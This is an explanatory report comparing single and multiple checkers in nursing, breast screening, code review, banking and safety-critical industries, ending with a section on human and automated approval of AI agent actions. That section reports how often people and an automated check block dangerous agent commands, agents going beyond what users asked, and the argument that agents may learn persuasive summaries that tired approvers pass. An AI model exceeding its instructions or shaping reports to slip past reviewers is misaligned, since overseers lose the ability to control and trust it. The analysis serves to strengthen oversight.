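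ISMP has a better argument about harm. Koyama and colleagues reasoned that even an effective double-check might prevent little injury, because so few administration errors injure anyone. That may be true of medicines in general, but ISMP answered that the average over all medicines is the wrong figure to use, because it recommends double-checks only for the medicines most likely to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. Still, no trial has shown that double-checks prevent injuries, even with those medicines.

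The 2026 trial supports ISMP's claim that properly independent checks can catch more errors, but not its estimate that they could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Moving from one nurse to two cut missed errors by about a third, which would bring a 10% rate down to 6.6%. The reduction among experienced nurses would bring it down to 4.8%. Independence made no clear difference for early-career nurses, so a hospital that enforced it might not get better checks from all its staff.

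Under Westbrook's alternative, the nurses who would gain most from a check might seldom ask for one. In Sydney, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for optional checks. In Westbrook's trial, however, early-career nurses gained nothing from double-checks, while experienced nurses caught the fewest errors alone and gained the most from a colleague's check. A colleague's help with a particular doubt could be more useful than a check that researchers have assigned, but the trial did not test this.

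Hospitals currently have a stronger case for dropping routine primed checks than for dropping independent checks by experienced nurses. A hospital that keeps some independent checks for its most dangerous medicines needs to give the nurses enough time and space to work separately.

### A study of stopping on six wards

Researchers in England are preparing to test single-checking in a 12-month feasibility study of six wards or services in three hospital trusts, described in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026). The study is meant to find out whether a full randomised trial is practical, and it has no comparison wards. Cancer wards are not eligible because they have their own rules for checking medicines.

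On each ward, the hospital will change its policy and remove the second-signature requirement from the electronic medicines system. Nurses will learn to do a safe single check, and managers will commit not to blame staff if something goes wrong. New and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the medicine but briefly discusses one point, such as a difficult calculation, with a colleague. This gives the colleague a specific question to answer and makes clear who is responsible for the dose.

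Research nurses will watch 30 to 90 doses per ward before the change and the same number afterwards, and compare what they saw with the patients' charts to find errors. This avoids relying on nurses to report their own mistakes. The researchers will also record how long checks take, whether urgent medicines arrive late and what other care nurses didn't have time to give. They will count the double-checks that nurses still make by choice, since the new policy may not change practice on the ward.

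With 360 to 1,080 doses, the study will be too small to show whether single-checking is safe, and the researchers plan no statistical tests. Before a randomised trial, they must agree on a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors at which they would still consider single-checking no worse than double-checking. This margin largely determines the size of the trial. If 10% of doses contain an error and the margin is two percentage points, a trial with the usual standards of certainty would need about 3,500 doses in each group, and more to account for similarities between doses on the same ward.

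Such a trial could show whether hospitals can safely replace double-checks as nurses now do them, which is mostly primed. It could not show whether independent double-checks would be better than either. The wards that switched would also get training, easier access to information about medicines and, where possible, fewer interruptions, any of which could reduce errors and hide the effect of losing the second nurse. To measure that effect separately, the researchers would need to give the same help to some wards that keep double-checking.

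## Inspection and sign-off in radiology, software and banking

Hospitals rarely know what each nurse noticed during a double-check, but breast screening programmes record each reader's verdict. In much of Europe, two readers, usually radiologists, examine every woman's mammograms, so researchers can count the cancers that only one of them saw. Software companies log who reviewed each change and for how long, but seldom which mistakes got through. Banks publish little about their checks unless one fails badly.

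### What a second reader of mammograms finds

A reader who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more tests. A recall is equivalent to an approver's objection, and recalling a healthy woman is like blocking a sound action. In England, disagreements go to arbitration by a third reader or a group. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch programme without arbitration. One reader's suspicion was enough for a recall there, so a woman normally avoided further tests only if both readers passed her, as under a unanimity rule.

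The English figures below come from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers a year of records from 33 centres.

| | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| Recalled by the first reader | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Recalled by at least one reader | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Recalled in the end | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Cancers found | 7,055 | 698 |
| Cancers found only by the second reader | 627 | 82 |
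| Gain over the first reader | 10% | 13% |

The second reader found about 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women in both the Netherlands and England. Dutch second readers recalled another 612 women, 530 of whom had no cancer. English second readers wanted to recall 18 more women for every extra cancer, but arbitration then cut recalls to 14% below the number that first readers alone had requested. The English programme therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than it would have with a single reader, which is impossible under a strict unanimity rule.

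Arbitrators can also dismiss a correct suspicion. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an older Dutch study, describes a case in which the first reader flagged a cancer, but the two readers cleared the mammogram after discussing it. Doctors diagnosed the cancer before the next screening.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled earlier research, much of it from the era of film mammograms. Across seven studies, double reading with arbitration or discussion raised detection from 460 to 497 cancers per 100,000 screens. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000 in the three studies that counted them. Recalls rose by 482 per 100,000, though that increase could be due to chance. The expert panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths and split almost evenly over whether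 the benefits were small or moderate.

Three of the studies allow a rough comparison with the product rule. Single readers caught 75% of cancers and pairs caught 83%, so a second reader cut the misses from 25% to 17%, whereas the rule predicts a cut to 6%. The actual reduction of about a third is close to what a second nurse achieved in the 2026 medicines trial. However, some of the missed cancers may have been invisible on the images, and no number of readers would have found those.

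The extra cancers also tended to be less dangerous. In England, the invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for other invasive cancers, and 31% of the extra cancers had not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the others. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman. A second reader who finds 10% more cancers may therefore prevent less than 10% more harm. The same could happen with approvals if first approvers already catch the most glaring errors.

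Evidence on a third checker is thinner. The radiographers who took the Dutch images also noted whether they would recall the woman. In Coolen and colleagues' study, a supervising radiologist reviewed cases that only the radiographer had found suspicious, and recalled 22 more women, six of whom had cancer. That added less than 1% to the total. In the older study, following up radiographers' suspicions revealed 36 cancers that two radiologists had missed, almost as many as the 37 that the second radiologist had added. The radiologists in the later study could see the radiographers' opinions, so they may already have acted on the useful ones.

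### How hard the readers look

These studies counted verdicts and cancers but did not time the readers. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net. If first readers relax because a second reader will follow, their results understate how well one radiologist could do alone and overstate the second reader's usefulness.

First readers would have to relax a lot for that to explain the whole benefit of a second reader. Doctors had diagnosed 866 cancers in the Dutch group by the next screening, and first readers had caught 616 of them. To match the pair, a radiologist working alone would have to catch those 616 and a third of the other 250. First checkers in inspection experiments did not relax, although early-career nurses did when a colleague would check after them.

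Screening programmes can also hold each reader accountable for missing cancers that a colleague caught. In the incentive models, this removes the reason to free-ride. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* sets out an audit of these misses for British clinics. The expected miss rate is about 10% of the cancers that the other reader found. Nobody has compared clinics that use the audit with clinics that don't, so its effect on diligence is unknown.

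### Cancers that both readers miss

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, published what both readers decided about 401,682 English women. Neither reader could see the other's verdict. By the end of the next screening round, 6,856 of the women had a diagnosis of breast cancer. Adding together the women at their first and later screenings gives these totals:

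| | Second reader recalled | Second reader passed |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 3,251 | 262 |
| First reader passed | 418 | 2,925 |

At face value, the first reader missed 49% of the cancers and the second missed 46%. Under the product rule, which assumes independent misses, both would have missed 23%, but both missed 43%. This comparison is unfair to the readers because many of the 2,925 cancers that both readers cleared probably grew later or did not show on the images.

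The product rule would fit the table only if 34 of those 2,925 cancers had been visible (262 × 418 ÷ 3,251). If a tenth had been visible, the pair would have missed 6.9% of all visible cancers, about three times the 2.2% expected from multiplying the two readers' separate miss rates. Readers who cannot see each other's verdicts therefore probably miss many of the same cancers, but the size of the overlap depends on how many of the later cancers a careful reader could have seen.

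The readers' false alarms overlapped too. Among women with no cancer diagnosis, the first reader recalled 4.3% and the second 3.9%. If their false alarms had been independent, 8.0% of these women would have been recalled by at least one reader, but only 5.8% were. Shared mistakes make a second approver less useful, but they also mean that a unanimity rule causes fewer false blocks than the simple formula predicts.

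### When the second reader can see the verdict

English clinics differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices among 1,119,191 women. Its data come from the same trial as the English figures above, so these studies do not independently confirm one another.

| First screening | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
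|---|---|---|
| Recalls after the first reader recalled | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Recalls after the first reader passed | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Seeing a recall made second readers more likely to agree with it, but seeing a pass made no difference. First readers pass about 95% of women, so a second reader already expects a pass and learns less from seeing one than from seeing a recall. Approvers would presumably worry most about the opposite pattern, in which a colleague's signature makes the next person more likely to sign.

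Blinding had no clear effect on how many cancers the programme found. Of the women it recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without. When an unblinded reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the case also skips arbitration, where a third person could have overruled it. First readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, even though there was no earlier verdict to influence them. This weakens the comparison, because clinics that hide verdicts may simply be more reluctant to recall women.

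Blinding seems to have mattered more in the Netherlands. Cooper and colleagues cite a study there in which the programme caught 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without. Radiologists switched between the two methods every month, so differences between clinics are unlikely to explain the gap. They also recalled more women when blinded, 3.3% compared with 2.8%.

The Dutch result may differ because there was no arbitration. An English reader who disagrees with a colleague is asking for a third opinion, whereas a Dutch reader who disagreed overruled the colleague and sent the woman to hospital. People may be less willing to do that when they know the colleague saw nothing wrong. If so, hiding the first verdict is most useful under a unanimity rule, where a single objection has the greatest consequences.

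Rank and experience probably matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 screenings in Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's verdict. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers. But with only 11 readers and 712 cancers, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and nobody recorded which second readers had looked at the first verdict.

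### Adding inspectors to software teams

Code reviewers check a change to a program for defects before it joins the shared code. The best test of how many reviewers a team needs is a 1990s experiment by Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large-Scale Software Development*. Professional developers were writing a commercial product, and for each inspection the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced colleagues. They also randomly varied whether one team or two inspected the code and, when there were two, whether the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second began.

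None of these changes significantly affected the share of defects that the inspections found, and some combinations made inspections take much longer to finish. Using four reviewers requires roughly four times as much attention as using one, so even a modest gain might not have justified the extra reviewers.

The experiment covered 88 inspections divided among several arrangements, and the quality of both code and reviewers varied a great deal, so it could have missed a useful improvement from extra reviewers. The result also does not establish social loafing, because four diligent reviewers who spot the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones would produce a similar result. In a later analysis of the same inspections, Porter and colleagues found that differences between reviewers and between pieces of code explained more of the variation than how the inspection was organised.

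A replication has cast doubt on evidence from ordinary projects that code with more reviewers has fewer defects. Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers*, cite several studies in which code with fewer reviewers later had more defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated one prominent analysis of this kind on its original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. They found no direct relation between measures of review, including the number of reviewers, and the defects that users later reported.

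The size of a component and its earlier defects predicted later ones much better. In the researchers' models, components with more reviewers also had more earlier defects, perhaps because teams assign more reviewers to troublesome code. This could hide a real benefit of extra reviewers, since the code with the most reviewers would have been the worst to begin with. Observational records cannot easily show whether extra reviewers help, so the lack of a larger follow-up to Porter's experiment is a serious gap.

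### Naming one reviewer

Meta lets programmers send a code change to a whole team for review. Any one reviewer can accept it, so the team faces a volunteer's dilemma. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested assigning an individual reviewer, using changes from about 12,500 programmers. For half of the programmers, whenever a change had gone only to a team, Meta's software picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. For the other half, the team remained collectively responsible.

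Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), so there was no sign that they rushed. One programmer worried that named reviewers would neglect other work, but changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer.

The experiment shows that a named person responds sooner, but Rigby and colleagues did not count defects, so it does not show whether that person finds more of them. It also does not test redundant approval, since one acceptance was enough in both groups. Viewing time was unchanged, so diffusion of responsibility seems to have delayed when somebody began to read, with no visible effect on how long that person then read. Under a unanimity rule, every approver has to respond anyway, so the danger is careless signing, which naming the approvers will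 not prevent because the rule already names them.

Many code reviewers never respond at all. Ruangwan and colleagues counted the replies to invitations for 230,090 changes in four large open-source projects.

| Project | Invitations ignored | Changes with at least one silent reviewer | Changes with no reply from any invited reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 41% | 66% | 13% |
| Qt | 23% | 47% | 2% |
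| LibreOffice | 12% | 16% | 7% |
| OpenStack | 10% | 23% | 1% |

Changes with more invited reviewers also had more who didn't reply, and in three of the projects the correlation was strong. This doesn't by itself show diffusion of responsibility. If each reviewer independently ignored a fifth of invitations, at least one would stay silent 36% of the time with two reviewers and 59% with four. To show diffusion, researchers would have to find that each person becomes less likely to reply as more people are invited. People's past habits were among the best predictors of whether they would reply, so an author who needs a second reader may do better to choose a reliable one than to invite several.

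### Catching an error from the other side of the ledger

A third Citigroup employee caught the bank's $81 trillion error in the account balances after two others had passed the payment. The third employee might have passed it too if they had looked at the same payment screen instead.

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff had entered the payment through a rarely used backup system. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the person entering the payment had to delete. An unfamiliar screen like this can mislead everyone who uses it, as Citibank's software did in the Revlon payment. The error was also more than 30 times the bank's total assets. A computer could have rejected any amount above a fixed limit, and adding more human checkers would not have made that check less reliable.

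According to the same report, Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. Outsiders can't calculate how likely the bank's approvers are to miss a large error from these numbers without knowing how many such errors they stopped. Errors that approvers catch don't make the news, so public cases from banking can show how two people miss the same error, but not how often a second signature helps.

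### Separating the checker from the work

Nuclear plants and airlines have rules meant to keep checkers independent. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) distinguishes concurrent verification from independent verification. In concurrent verification, two people working together each confirm the component and the action before one of them acts. In independent verification, one person does the work, and another comes later, alone, to determine the equipment's state.

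Suppose an operator has to close a valve. Under independent verification, a colleague who did not watch later takes the procedure, finds the valve by its label and tests its position. If the operator closed the wrong valve, the colleague should find the right one still open. A colleague who had walked over with the operator might have stopped at the same wrong valve. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann likewise assume more dependence between tasks that are close together in time or place.

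The separation leaves any error in place until the second person arrives. This is acceptable for a valve that matters only when the plant restarts, but not for an act that does immediate or irreversible damage. For those acts, the handbook recommends concurrent verification, even though the two people can easily influence each other. The same problem arises when people approve irreversible actions. An organisation can avoid it by letting approvers examine the plan separately before anybody acts, provided the plan contains enough information to reveal the error.

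Under U.S. airline rules, if maintenance done badly could endanger an aircraft, the person who did the work may not perform the required inspection. Airlines must keep inspectors organisationally separate from mechanics, and only the inspectors' own supervisors may overrule them, so a senior mechanic in a hurry cannot override a correct objection. For twin-engined aircraft that fly far from airports, the rules also limit when one mechanic may do the same job on both engines during a single visit. This addresses the kind of shared mistake that stopped the L-1011's engines.

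These rules follow from what engineers know about dependence, but measurements of how many errors they prevent are hard to find. The nearest experimental support comes from simulated rail control, where pairs who checked separately were more accurate than pairs who checked together. But a rule can achieve little by itself, as the Sydney hospital's policy on double-checks showed. The hospital relied on two people in the same room to keep quiet, whereas a nuclear plant that sends the second person on a separate trip makes priming harder.

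### Planting threats in the luggage

The fake threats that airports add to X-ray images of bags also test screeners' attention during normal work. Screeners who report one see a message that it was fake, and those who let it pass see a message that they missed it. Supervisors can then compare screeners, including any who work in pairs.

Planted threats make finds less rare and also provide individual feedback, which stopped loafing in the Berlin monitoring experiments. Laboratory tests of planted targets had mixed results, and airport records cannot settle whether planting threats helps. The records show how many fictional threats screeners catch, but not how many real ones they would have caught without the software. Airports that plant no threats have too few finds to provide a comparison.

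Testing an individual approver also takes many planted errors. If the approver misses about 10% of errors, an organisation needs about 140 to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Baggage screeners see enough bags to make this practical. But if an approver handles 10 serious decisions a week and one in 20 is planted, reaching 140 would take more than five years. The organisation would need to pool results across approvers or run separate exercises, in which approvers might try harder than usual.

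### Where another checker was worth having

The clearest gains came in breast screening, where an error can do serious harm and a second reading costs little. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening at €66, less than a tenth of which goes to the radiologists. If the two readings cost the same, the second costs at most about €3.30, or about €4,000 for each extra cancer it finds, excluding the cost of extra recalls. In the geriatric ward trial, by comparison, preventing each recorded medication error took about 20 hours of nursing time, and most such errors do no harm.

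Readers in English screening disagreed about only 3% to 4% of women, so a third opinion on those cases took little time and removed many false alarms. Approvers have less reason to suppress a doubt when they know a colleague can settle it quickly. However, arbitration weakens the unanimity rule, because an arbitrator can overrule the one person who was right.

The choice of checker mattered at least as much as the number. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, only the second reader saw 37 of the cancers, and two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of those. The European Commission panel noted that double reading helped more when readers were less experienced, and that it increased recalls and false alarms among those who read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. In the 2026 medicines trial, by contrast, only experienced nurses clearly benefited from a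 second check. An organisation therefore can't assume that its most or least experienced staff will gain more, and has to compare their separate verdicts to find out.

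## Several people approving one AI action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task, for example by editing files and running commands. Many agents ask a person for approval before doing anything risky, and an organisation can require approval from two or three people instead. The benefit of the extra approvers depends first on how often one person stops a bad action.

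### How often one person refuses

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people approving commands from Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. The agent repeatedly asked them for permission to run routine commands, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

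The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command or take a similar step. Most of those steps are safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. When the agent presents a whole plan, people reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more closely, but many of those who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently and have not spotted a danger.

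Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers. It has a commercial interest in the result, because customers let the agent do more work when they don't have to approve each command. The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed. An engineer guarding a live customer database would probably check commands more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check was better than asking people constantly, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's other security results.

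The automated check also did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company wrote that people who carefully approve every action would arguably be worse off switching to the automated check, and it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation is most likely to want several approvals for those changes.

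### What more approvers would add

A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands misses 86.4%. By the product rule, two such people both miss 0.864 × 0.864, or 75%, of the commands, so together they catch 25%. The table also gives the results for fresh and tired approvers.

| Approvers | Early in a session | Average | After 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 13.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 25% | 10% |
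| 3 | 43% | 35% | 14% |
| 16 | 95% | 90% | 56% |
| Number needed to match the automated check | about 12 | 16 | about 43 |

Sixteen approvers would also block a lot of harmless work. Users reject 3% of single requests. If all those requests were sound, and 16 approvers each independently rejected 3%, together they would block 39% of sound commands.

Even the 25% catch rate for two approvers assumes that neither relaxes because of the other. If having a colleague lowered each person's rate from 13.6% to 7%, the pair would catch no more than one person working alone. The testers had no colleague to rely on, and their rate still fell further than that within a single session.

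Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the results could mean either that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or that about one person in seven reads every command and the rest read none. In both cases, two people picked at random would catch 25% of dangerous commands on average. But if only a few people read the commands, most fixed pairs would catch nothing, and an organisation would gain far more by finding a careful reader than by adding approvers at random. It could find out which case applies by planting several harmless test commands for each approver over time.

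In the same data, testers were more likely to miss a command if the automated check had also missed it. They blocked six of the 116 commands the check missed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if every command was different, but one or two unusual commands could explain it if many testers saw the same few.

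Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, rather than the 90.5% predicted by independence. The data do not include how often two people miss the same command. If the commands the check missed are as much harder for everybody as they were for the testers, sixteen people would catch 88% of all commands instead of 90%, but two people would catch only about a tenth of a percentage point less. Two approvers like these would miss most dangerous commands simply because each of them catches so few.

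### Where rules require several people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

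The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. It also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scanner at a door, because these are not remote identification under the Act.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026.

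The article requires separate verification but does not explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Such a log would prove that two people had confirmed a match, but not that either had looked carefully.

Two verifiers are also likely to make the same mistakes here. When a system wrongly matches a stranger to somebody in the database, it is usually because the two look alike, so the errors that reach the verifiers are often the hardest to see by comparing faces. A second verifier would probably add more by checking where the suspect was at the time than by comparing the same two pictures again.

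Software platforms require a second person for a different reason, which is to stop programmers from using an AI agent to get around rules against approving their own work. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a project's owners can require a certain number of approvals before a change goes in. Someone who asks GitHub's agent, Copilot, to write a change can approve the result, but that approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else must approve it too. This resembles the airline rule that keeps mechanics from inspecting their own repairs.

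However, the required approvals don't all have to come from people. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a trial feature, off by default, that lets project owners count Copilot's review as one of them. A project that requires two approvals could then accept one from Copilot and one from a person without changing its written rule.

Reports about Amazon show how easily accounts of such rules become confused. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The requirement followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, including four serious incidents in one week (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times also reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes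 as a factor until somebody deleted the reference.

Amazon denied reports that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. But NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. Both accounts can be true if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, with or without AI. Amazon also says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems in its cloud business after a disruption in December 2025, which it blames on a misconfigured access role and not on AI.

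In the one incident Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it.

### Pressures that affect all the approvers together

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several people each had to approve the same action by an AI agent. The closest evidence is *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in which small teams of child-protection workers used an algorithm's advice. Larger teams did not gain detectably more efficiency from the tool. But the teams discussed each case and decided together, and their size varied from day to day for reasons that may have affected the results.

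A direct experiment could be fairly small. If two approvers catch 25% of dangerous commands and one catches 13.6%, a trial with about 180 pairs and 180 people working alone would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that loafing had cut a pair's rate from 25% to 20% would take nearly 1,000 pairs in each group. Until somebody runs such a trial, anyone predicting how well several approvers will do has to combine studies of one person overseeing an agent with evidence from other occupations.

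Those studies suggest that approvers of the same agent will often be careless at the same time. One reason is the number of requests. A unanimity rule sends every request to every approver, so a busy agent tires all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second looks safer only if the person stays equally attentive. In the paper's demonstration, safety was greatest when the safeguard referred only some of the agent's actions.

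The paper also reports that when reviewers judged which of 125 actions were risky, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some objections under a unanimity rule will therefore reflect different views of acceptable risk, so an organisation can't assume that reviewers who approved an action that others objected to missed an error.

Another shared influence is what the agent reports about its own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. To check its work afterwards, many relied on the plan it had given them, on whether its code passed the tests, or on a quick look at its summary of the changes. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues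 relied on them to know exactly what the code did.

If two approvers both take the plan as proof of what the agent did, any difference between plan and action will mislead both. In Yellman's terms, this is a common external cause, and hiding each approver's verdict from the other does not prevent it. We cannot tell from the interviews how often this happens. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that were easy to review afterwards.

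In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch errors in code that passes its tests. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

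Participants fixed the hardest defect only 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. If two people worked independently at those rates, at least one would fix the hardest defect 15% of the time and the easiest 94% of the time. Adding a second approver would still leave most of the hard defects in place, and both approvers would probably feel sure of their verdict. These rates are rough because only about 12 people encountered each defect.

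Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of three user studies, found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's list of steps. The studies then tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Giving every approver this display could make them all more confident but no more accurate.

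The approvers of one action share its deadline, so time pressure also tends to affect them all at once. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they accepted worse work when they were in a hurry. One said that when very busy, they might not even notice they were doing it. In the programming tasks, people who fixed a hidden defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra 5 minutes must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller.

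Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how approvers' carelessness could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on what people approve, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired people approve those. Every approver would then face more persuasive summaries. The three argue for this effect but do not measure it. Their argument still gives developers a reason not to treat two approvals as proof that an action was sound.

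### Fewer and weightier requests

The evidence for sending people fewer requests is the most direct, because some of it comes from people approving AI actions. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and dangerous ones are equally likely at any point. Suppose also that approvers catch 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 they see and 5% after that.

| Arrangement | Requests each person sees | Dangerous requests caught |
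|---|---|---|
| One person approves all 100 | 100 | 11% |
| Two people divide the 100 between them | 50 | 17% |
| Two people both approve all 100 | 100 | 20% |
| A filter passes 50 on, and two people both approve them | 50 | 31% |

Requiring both people to approve everything catches only slightly more than dividing the requests, but takes twice the work. The last row assumes that the filter sends every dangerous request to the pair. If it missed a tenth of them, the pair would catch 28%, still more than under the other arrangements.

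A filter may be able to remove many approval requests without removing the dangerous ones. In the set-up for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model allowed eight of 18 actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Eighteen actions are too few to establish how reliable such a model would be in daily use.

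A more selective filter would also make errors more common among the requests that people see. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the filter flags 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the safe ones, the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' commands. Of 10,000 commands, the filter would flag about 49, and nine of those would be dangerous. Dangerous commands would then make up 18% of what people review, up from 0.1%. About one dangerous command would pass unflagged, but tired approvers would have had little chance of catching it.

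If the organisation lets people release flagged commands, and those people are no more careful than Anthropic's testers, two approvers would wrongly release 75% of the dangerous ones. A filter that blocked them outright would be safer. People are probably more suspicious of a flagged command than of a routine one, but nobody has measured by how much. The organisation could leave the block in place unless both approvers record a specific reason for lifting it. This would slow down some legitimate work, though in Claude Code the agent usually finds another way to proceed after a block.

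*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes sending people the cases where an automated check is uncertain, with a note of what evidence is missing. In its experiment, the check prevented many unsafe results without human help. But each type of display had only 20 users, and half of the proposals that participants reviewed were malicious, so professionals who rarely see a bad request may do worse.

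*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends sending only high-impact actions to people and limiting how many each reviewer handles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and presenting it as one batch. The 39% rejection rate for plans somewhat supports this, but a batch can hide one dangerous step among many sound ones. Batches seem safest for work that people can undo, so an irreversible step would need its own request.

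### Different questions for each approver

Research on loafing and research on shared mistakes both favour giving approvers different questions, although none of it involved people approving AI actions.

Anthropic's review of its automated check suggests a useful way to divide the work among approvers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. The person who gave the instruction can best judge whether it covered the action, while an engineer who runs the affected system can better judge what the action would change and whether anyone could reverse it.

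When approvers divide the possible problems between them, fewer errors are checked twice. Two people who both look for every problem, each with the testers' catch rate, together catch 25% of dangerous commands. If each looks for only half of the possible problems, each has to catch 25% of that half for the pair to do as well, which is nearly double the testers' rate.

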